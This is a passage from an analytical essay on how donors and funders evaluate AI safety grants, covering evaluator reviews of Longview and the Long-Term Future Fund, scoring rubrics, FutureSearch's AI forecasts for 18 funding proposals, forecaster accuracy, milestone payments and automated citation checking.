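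Confidentiality is another obstacle, and some of the reasons for it are good. Open Philanthropy doesn't publish grants when doing so could endanger a grantee or help political opponents prepare. A lobbying group can't name a privately sympathetic senator without losing that senator's support. But secrecy also protects weak grants from scrutiny. The former grantmaker wrote that many of the most impressive successes he knew of were too sensitive to describe, and suggested that people considering the career ask grantmakers for more evidence in private, which a small donor can't easily do.

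People would dispute the inputs to impact estimates even if all the evidence were public. One Long-Term Future Fund manager had told the Center's director that funders might compare projects by microdooms averted per dollar, but later decided that correct estimates were very difficult to make and that funders mostly had to make qualitative guesses. Someone replying to *Review of past grants*, which discusses a $100,000 grant for a video game, told donors that analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's "does not exist" for work on the long-term future, and that anyone offering to sell it was lying. The same person advised donors who insist on that standard to choose global health charities instead, but expected those charities to do far less good.

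The director replied that a rough number with honest error bars is still better than none. He added that if grantmakers can't estimate a project's impact even to within a factor of ten, they should stop picking individual grants and fund every plausible project in the most effective category, which he believes is advocacy. That conclusion doesn't follow, because someone who can't tell whether one project is ten times better than another will have the same trouble comparing advocacy with research. His ranking of the categories is also an impact estimate, and he doesn't put a number on it.

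Public criticism is also risky in a field this small, where a rejected applicant may be a future colleague and other donors may copy a negative review. The former grantmaker found that he had to word messages carefully because applicants read so much into them. A vague rejection protects the applicant's reputation but leaves them unable to correct a mistake.

### Outside reviews of charities and funders

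No organization publishes calculations for AI safety that donors can read and dispute, as GiveWell does for global health. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)* names Founders Pledge as the only impact-focused charity evaluator that covers AI risks, and Founders Pledge's 2026 post has no cost-effectiveness figures. In 2021, NunoSempere evaluated several organizations that work on the long-term future, but nobody has continued these evaluations.

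*‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* describes one person's attempt to fill the gap in about 20 hours, and proposes a similar role for Manifund. The author planned to estimate what another dollar would achieve at each AI safety nonprofit, but there were more than 50, so he or she narrowed the field to 13 groups whose research might make superintelligent systems safer, and then to the six that were openly seeking donations. The author couldn't rank the six and published no estimates of their cost-effectiveness. Abramovitch and Chen's ranking of video channels was a separate attempt to fill the gap.

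If a project is still looking for money after the big funders have had a chance to fund it, a small donor may assume that they found something wrong with it. Unless the funders publish their reasons, the donor can't tell a bad project from one that never applied or fell outside a funder's remit. Timaeus, a research group, got its start-up money through Manifund several months before Open Philanthropy funded it, so a donor who had waited for Open Philanthropy would have missed the chance to help launch it.

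The Center's director attended a conference session on the same idea and thought it outrageous that amateurs were debating which metrics to use when professionals had already worked this out. Professionals have worked it out for homelessness, where they count occupied apartments, which is close to what the funder wants. No foundation has an equivalent measure for AI catastrophe, so the people at the session were right to find it difficult to decide whether to count citations.

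The public database grantmaking.ai instead publishes reviewers' opinions. Brooks announced a first round of $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, enough for 20 to 200 projects. All applications, reviews and decisions would be public, so people could later check which reviewers' picks had done well. When a reader asked about the risks, Brooks mentioned poor reviews, popularity contests and harm from public criticism. One idea was to show negative comments only to verified funders. This would protect applicants but hide criticism, which is the hardest information to get, from everyone else.

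Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, reviewed Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund and wider grantmaking (Townsend 2023, *Evaluation report*). Townsend found the reasoning careful and easy to follow. He looked hard for gaps in the case for one technical grant and found no important ones, but he lacked the expertise to check most of its key premises and had to trust Longview and its advisers. Longview had also redacted some documents, including its calculation of how much to give one grantee. Townsend saw only one project that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then declined to fund, so he learned little about how it rejects projects.

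Longview relied on numbers less than its website suggests. Townsend found that forecasts were optional and that Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. He checked one set himself and found that the grantee had done at least as well as Longview predicted. Longview had no clear metric for a grant's benefits and no defined funding bar. Its staff ranked the available projects informally and funded those at the top. Townsend accepted their argument that maintaining a bar is too much work to be worthwhile for a funder that makes few grants.

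The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications and had a funding bar, but its process came out worse than that of the fund Longview managed. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* reports that the Long-Term Future Fund needed to improve its response times and written reasoning. The evaluators couldn't justify preferring either fund, so they recommended both and split their own fund's money equally between them. The equal split was reasonable, but it wasn't a finding that the two funds were equally good. Townsend disclosed that Giving What We Can had a conflict of interest, because it had started the fund Longview managed and written that fund's public reports.

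A year later, Giving What We Can's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* was harsher on a global health fund run by Founders Pledge. The fund's stated bar for grants was at least ten times the value of giving cash to poor households. The reviewers decided not to recommend the fund after finding enough errors and poorly justified inputs in some of its calculations that some grants might fall below that bar. The senior researcher who managed the fund had also just left.

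The health fund, which had a numerical bar, failed to get a recommendation partly because reviewers could check its arithmetic, while Longview's fund was recommended without having a bar. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the health fund had to compete with GiveWell and Longview had no rival of that quality. But a funder that cares about its reputation could easily conclude that it is safer not to publish a calculation. Reviewers can counter this by treating a missing estimate as a weakness too. They should also remember that Giving What We Can found a lot of subjective judgment even in GiveWell's models.

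These reviews no longer help AI safety donors much. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed both funds among its next priorities, but according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Longview is closing the Emerging Challenges Fund. A new Transformative AI Fund has a similar scope to the Long-Term Future Fund but a different team, so the old evaluation doesn't apply to it. Giving What We Can approached eight candidates and hoped to complete several evaluations in this area in 2026, but it fell short.

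### Rubrics and unsupported figures

A rubric would have helped the Center for AI Policy, which wanted to know what its funders expected. It might also help a funder spot an unsupported impact figure, depending on which criteria it scores.

The director recommends criteria that different people would score alike, such as the number of meetings, papers, videos or laws per dollar. ControlAI would score very well on meetings, since it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers. But its estimate of a 10% chance of a global ban wouldn't affect its score, because the rubric wouldn't cover it. One grantmaker objected that groups would fill their calendars with low-value meetings to raise their scores. The director proposed scoring the quality of meetings as well. That would discourage padding, but even an excellent meeting isn't evidence that a treaty will follow.

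A rubric that instead gave points for the size of the claimed impact would be worse than no rubric, because an applicant who claimed to be 25 times better than the alternative would beat a more honest one who claimed to be three times better. Giving points for including any estimate would be only slightly better, because applicants would learn to supply one, and they could produce it in an afternoon with a spreadsheet.

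The useful criterion is the figure's evidential basis. Even then, adding up the points can hide the problem. Suppose a funder scores two applicants on five criteria worth 20 points each:

| Criterion | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 18 | 13 |
| Track record | 18 | 13 |
| Plan | 17 | 13 |
| Budget | 17 | 13 |
| Evidence for the impact estimate | 2 | 15 |
| Total | 72 | 67 |

Applicant A wins even though its impact estimate is close to a pure guess. That may be the right decision, since a strong team with a good plan can deserve money even if it can't forecast its effect on extinction. But somebody could later quote A's estimate as having passed a rigorous review. NUSAP avoids this problem by grading an estimate on its worst factor.

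A funder could get the same protection by using the evidence score as a threshold instead of adding it to the total. If an estimate scores below, say, 10 out of 20 on evidence, the funder disregards the estimate and judges the project on everything else. Applicants then have no reason to invent a figure rather than admit they have none. If the estimate passes, the funder can shrink it and compare it with the funding bar.

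Funders could test a rubric on their old grants before using it on new applicants. Two people who don't know how the grants turned out would score the original applications separately. If their scores differ widely, the criteria are too vague. If the scores agree, the funder can check whether they predicted results better than the investigators' own forecasts, which Coefficient Giving has tracked internally for years.

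## Forecasting what 18 proposals would achieve

Coefficient Giving keeps its staff's forecasts private, but donors can now buy forecasts about a grant for a few dollars. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* reports how an AI forecaster judged 18 open funding requests in AI safety in August 2026. It made separate forecasts for each proposal receiving none, part, and all of the amount sought. FutureSearch sells the forecaster, so the exercise also advertises its product. All 54 forecasts cost $57, or about $3 per proposal. The forecaster ran an average of 78 searches and read an average of 39 pages for each proposal.

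Every forecast addressed a version of the same question: by December 31, 2028, will a named outside actor take a costly, publicly documented action that relies on work the project produced after August 1, 2026? FutureSearch treats this as a proxy for impact and chose a specific outcome for each organization. For ControlAI, the outcome is that 250 sitting lawmakers from the European Parliament or G7 countries other than the US are listed on its campaign statements. For Transluce, which makes tools for examining AI models, the outcome is that two leading AI companies or government institutes document using those tools in official evaluations. Passing citations and social media posts don't count. The exercise left out proposals that didn't fit the question, such as those from Mox and the podcast Doom Debates.

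### Why a grant can predict success without causing it

Comparing funded projects with unfunded ones doesn't show a donor how much a grant would change the outcome, because funders try to choose projects that are likely to succeed. Suppose half of all proposed projects are strong and succeed 60% of the time, and the rest are weak and succeed 20% of the time, with or without a grant. If a funder supports 80% of the strong projects and 20% of the weak ones, 52% of the funded projects will succeed, compared with 28% of the unfunded ones, even though the grants had no effect.

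AI forecasts can have the same problem. In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, Claude Opus 5 put the chance of an AI disaster costing over $1 billion at 62% if the US passed a pause on frontier AI training before the end of 2026, and at 8% if it didn't. Claude gave the pause a 1.5% chance of passing. Its forecast was higher with a pause because it reasoned that only a severe shock could get one passed so quickly, not because it expected a pause to cause disasters. The forecast may have been sensible, but a politician could easily have taken it as an argument against a pause.

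The company's remedy is a paragraph of extra instructions telling the AI to imagine advising the decision maker in person, shortly before the decision, and to forecast the outcome under each option separately. FutureSearch expects this to work when a specific person is deciding, supplies the relevant context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. It doesn't claim to have solved causal forecasting in general. Most grants fit these conditions fairly well, but FutureSearch's *Forecast a Decision* notes that the published run included no extra context from a donor, such as who else was considering the proposals.

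Other funders complicate the comparison. In the forecast for a $0 donation, they may step in, which is correct for estimating a counterfactual effect. In the forecast for a full donation, the gift may also attract more money, and the rationale for ControlAI includes the point that a large public contribution would be a strong signal to others. If $1 million attracts another $1 million, the resulting gain costs $2 million, and each donor could claim all of it.

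Users can change these assumptions. FutureSearch's *Decision*, the tool's documentation, gives the example of a publicly announced grant that no other funder would replace. Assuming this would probably lower the forecast for a $0 donation and make the grant look more valuable. An anonymous gift might look less valuable because it wouldn't attract other funders as a public one could.

### Two rankings of the same proposals

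FutureSearch sorted the proposals by how many percentage points the full donation would add. Dividing each gain by the amount requested gives a very different order. These are 11 of the 18:

| Organization and outcome | Request | No donation | Full donation | Gain in points | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp: safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 20 |
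| Understanding Trust: two safety groups adopt its research | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 | 7.6 |
| Token taxes: an official document cites its memo | $370,000 | 41% | 62% | 21 | 5.7 |
| ControlAI: 250 lawmakers sign | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 | 3.1 |
| Apart Research: two safety groups build on or cite its work | $820,000 | 37% | 59% | 22 | 2.7 |
| PauseAI US: ten members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | 8 | 1.8 |
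| Tarbell Center: two official proceedings cite its journalism | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 | 1.8 |
| Evitable: two politicians or civic groups join or cite its campaigns | $1.49 million | 57% | 83% | 26 | 1.7 |
| Transluce: two labs or institutes document using its tools | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Timaeus: two safety groups use its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Forethought: two policy documents rely on its research | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 9 | 0.3 |

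Ranking the 18 proposals by forecast gain per dollar instead of total forecast gain moves ControlAI from first to sixth and AI Safety Camp from joint twelfth to first. Ranking by gain per dollar mostly favors small requests, because the largest request is 58 times the smallest while the largest gain is only about ten times the smallest. For example, the forecast gain is ten points for both AI Safety Camp, which requested $50,000, and Transluce, which requested $1.96 million.

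This could reflect real diminishing returns, or the forecaster may be responding more to the idea of "full funding" than to the amount of money. A donor could easily test this by asking for forecasts of the same project at $50,000, $500,000 and $5 million.

The gain per dollar also depends on how much a donor gives. The first $250,000 raises ControlAI's chance from 39% to 54%, or six percentage points per $100,000. The next $750,000 adds 16 points, or about two per $100,000. A donor with $250,000 should therefore use the rate of six, not the average of 3.1 across the full $1 million.

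Neither order ranks the projects by worth, and FutureSearch gives the same warning about its own table. AI Safety Camp gains about 6.5 times as many points per dollar as ControlAI, so ControlAI is the better choice only if its outcome is worth more than about 6.5 times as much as AI Safety Camp's. A donor who cares about a treaty may well think it is. AI Safety Camp also exists largely to train researchers, and a question about who adopts its outputs doesn't measure most of that benefit.

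### How the choice of outcome changes the gain

Someone has to decide how many signatures count as success, and that decision can make the same donation look good or bad. Suppose the number of signatures ControlAI ends up with follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 90, centered on 225 without a donation and 297 with $1 million. These made-up values reproduce the forecasts of 39% and 70%. Changing only the target then gives:

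| Signatures required | No donation | $1 million | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 80% | 95% | 15 |
| 250 | 39% | 70% | 31 |
| 400 | 3% | 13% | 10 |

The donation buys 72 signatures in every row. ControlAI might not have topped the ranking if FutureSearch had chosen a target of 150 or 400.

Targets that are very easy or very hard leave little room for a gain. Tarbell gains only 3 points, partly because it has a 78% chance of success without the donation. PauseAI US starts at 7%, and funding its full request would more than double that chance but add only 8 points. Timaeus starts at 46%, so the difficulty of its target doesn't explain its small gain. The forecaster apparently expects other people to use Timaeus's methods, or not, regardless of this donation.

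A donor can avoid some of this by forecasting a quantity. The ControlAI rationale estimates that $250,000 would bring in 25 to 45 extra signatures, or one for every $5,600 to $10,000. This cost per signature doesn't depend on a target, and a donor could compare it with the cost at another organization that collects lawmakers' signatures.

The starting point can also change. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 70 UK lawmakers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. The government refused. Many of the 70 may already have been ControlAI supporters. But if momentum from the request added 50 signatures to both of the averages above, the forecasts would rise to 61% and 86%, and the gain would fall to 25 percentage points.

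Even a perfect forecast of signatures would not show how uptake affects decisions or how those decisions affect risk. The 70% forecast for ControlAI is not comparable with ControlAI's own estimate of a 10% chance of a global ban. A harmful project that attracted powerful users would also do well under this method.

### What the forecaster missed

The AI forecaster did not contact applicants, which a human grantmaker normally would, so it couldn't learn things that aren't on the web, such as whether a founder is about to leave or another donor has privately promised the money. FutureSearch also warns that the AI spends less effort on red flags that barely affect the chance of uptake. For example, a project with poor financial controls could still produce a paper that two safety groups cite.

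The written rationales may contain mistakes. Staff checked the most important claims for only three of the 18 proposals: ControlAI, Transluce and the GPAI Policy Lab, which wants to develop ways of proving how a company trained a model. They also gave Claude Code, an ordinary AI agent, the same information and instructions for these three:

| Proposal | FutureSearch, no donation | Claude Code, no donation |
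|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 39% | 55% |
| Transluce | 21% | 25% |
| GPAI Policy Lab | 11% | 28% |

FutureSearch's forecaster was more careful than Claude about ControlAI. It counted only sitting lawmakers who were listed individually and got 120 to 130, whereas Claude accepted the charity's totals of more than 125 in the UK and 30 in Canada. Claude also described an evaluation of the campaign as independent, despite a disclaimer about overlap between its authors and ControlAI's staff.

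But Claude found favorable evidence about the GPAI Policy Lab that FutureSearch's forecaster had missed. The lab's chief executive sits on a scientific panel that advises the EU on its AI Act, and enforcement of the Act's rules for general-purpose AI had just begun. In two of the three cases, the forecasts differed by 16 or 17 points, more than the median gain of 13 points across the 18 proposals. The gains could still be right if each system made the same mistake at every funding level. Running the whole exercise ten times would cost about $570 and show how much the gains vary between runs, though not whether they are right.

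### How accurate AI forecasters are

On ordinary questions, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professionals beat a team of the top ten bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, by only 0.26 points per question, a gap well within the range of chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

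FutureSearch's system does well in public contests. It came fifth in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September, behind two other AIs and two humans, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. FutureSearch also reports placing second among 284 entrants in a Metaculus bot tournament and 19th among 506 on ForecastBench.

FutureSearch says its forecaster outperforms every leading off-the-shelf agent. Its evidence comes from its own benchmark of questions that have already resolved, which the AI answers using only documents from before the outcome. On yes-or-no questions, the forecaster's average squared error was 0.112, against 0.116 for Claude Opus 5. (Always answering 50% would score 0.25.) The lead is statistically significant but small, and FutureSearch's forecast is partly built from Claude Opus 5's answers. *Evaluating Strategic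 Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reported a lead of 0.011 over the best single agent on an earlier benchmark. A donor could therefore probably get most of the accuracy from a general-purpose model with the right instructions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company sells human forecasts, so it has a stake too, but its criticisms are specific. ForecastBench compares forecasts by the latest AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Those humans worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

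*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) supports the last point. It reports that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August reliably beat the market price they received, after allowing for the number of tests. The same is true of the superforecasters' median forecast. Grant proposals rarely have a market price, so a system that relies on prices would usually have nothing to copy.

Forecasts about grants are also harder than the usual benchmark questions. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as what will happen if a certain party wins an election, and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The test was about a year old when Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* described it. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at such questions.

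Researchers are now testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a grant. The results won't transfer perfectly to AI safety charities, but they could show whether an AI can distinguish cause from correlation.

AI progress is also hard to forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. This summer they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, in 2026. If AI advances faster than the forecaster expects, lawmakers could become much more willing to sign ControlAI's statements, and a research agenda could become obsolete before anyone adopts it.

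### What donors will learn by 2029

Some outcomes could happen early, but nobody can score all 18 forecasts until after December 31, 2028. Even then, the headline result, a gain of 31 points, can't be checked directly, because each project will have received only one amount of money. For example, if ControlAI gets its $1 million and reaches 250 signatures, donors won't know whether it would have reached 250 anyway.

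The combined results won't help much either. Adding up the probabilities gives about 5.9 expected successes if this donor funds nobody and 8.5 if the donor funds everybody. Even if the projects' outcomes were independent, luck would typically move the total by almost two, so seven successes would be very weak evidence of whether the donations worked.

The errors probably aren't independent, because FutureSearch adjusts its forecasts using a common set of drivers behind major events, described in its *The shared world model behind every forecast*. For the three featured proposals, this slightly lowered some probabilities to allow for the difficulty of dealing with AI labs and governments. If that adjustment is wrong, it could be wrong for many of the 18 proposals at once.

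Funders could choose among borderline projects by lottery, as NunoSempere suggested for fellowships. Donors could then learn more, because getting a grant would no longer be evidence of a borderline project's quality.

### Milestones, markets and payment after results

Forecasters who are wrong lose little apart from some reputation. Funders can give an applicant more to lose by tying part of the payment to a milestone. For example, a donor could give ControlAI $250,000 now and the other $750,000 only if it is on course for 250 signatures. Steady growth from 125 would take it to about 200 by the end of 2027.

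Applicants who expect to miss the target then have a reason to say so early. But a charity can't hire staff with money it may never receive, and it may collect easy signatures instead of useful ones. Meeting the milestone also doesn't prove that the grant was responsible. By FutureSearch's figures, 39 of every 70 successes at full funding would have happened without the donation.

Milestones are useful even if no payment depends on them. In 2023 the Federation of American Scientists (2024) worked with Metaculus on a pilot in which experts reviewed five life science proposals. The organizers consulted each project's leaders to define two milestones per proposal, and reviewers made three forecasts for each milestone. The idea, set out in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (Wu and Dworkin, 2023), is to make reviewers state what they usually leave implicit when they weigh a project's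 risks against its value. An AI safety funder could also consult project leaders, which would have helped FutureSearch choose better outcomes to forecast for groups like AI Safety Camp.

In a prediction market, forecasters lose money when they are wrong. A funder could open one market on whether a project will succeed if it gets a grant and another on whether it will succeed without one. Organizers refund the bets in whichever market doesn't apply. The gap between the two prices wouldn't measure the grant's effect, because traders know that funders prefer strong applicants. Awarding grants at random would fix that problem. Even then, a small project would attract few traders, so an applicant who stood to gain $1 million might find it worthwhile to spend a few thousand dollars pushing up the price.

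A donor who pays after results doesn't need a forecast. Investors cover a project's costs, and the donor later pays them according to what the project achieved. This moves the risk to people who believe the claim. If investors accept ControlAI's estimate of a 10% chance that one year's $50 million budget leads to a ban, they should want at least $500 million for success. An investor who thinks the chance is 1% would want $5 billion.

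This works best for outcomes people can see, such as a finished tool or a signed treaty, and nobody can observe an extinction that didn't happen. It can also encourage recklessness, because investors would share in the reward if a project went well but wouldn't cover the damage if it caused a disaster. The donor would have to reduce the payment for risks the project took, even if no disaster happened, and that requires another impact estimate.

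### Checking claims against their sources

Donors can check the claims behind an estimate without waiting until 2029. An automated checker compares a claim with the page it cites, then labels the claim as supported or not. This could have caught the career calculator's mistake of attributing a 0.75% risk of catastrophe to Samotsvety.

The labels also need checking. On Longterm Wiki's *EA and Longtermist Wins and Losses*, an AI model marked a citation as "contradicted" with 75% confidence. Its notes list five claims that the source doesn't support, including one about how many people a malaria charity has protected, but none that the source contradicts. The difference matters to an applicant because an unsupported claim may only need a better citation, while a contradicted one is wrong if the source is right.

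The 75% is the model's stated confidence, not a measured error rate. A funder could measure the error rate by having people check a sample of claims by hand. Suppose an automated checker catches 80% of bad citations and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If ten of an applicant's 100 citations are bad, the checker will flag eight of those and nine good ones, so more than half of its warnings will be false. It would still save time, because a person would have to read 17 sources instead of 100.

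A source check doesn't show whether the source had good reasons for its number. A donor appeal that cites ControlAI for a 10% chance of a ban would pass, because ControlAI did publish that figure. The checker would have to follow the citation to the footnote about gut feeling and report that ControlAI gives no further support for the figure.
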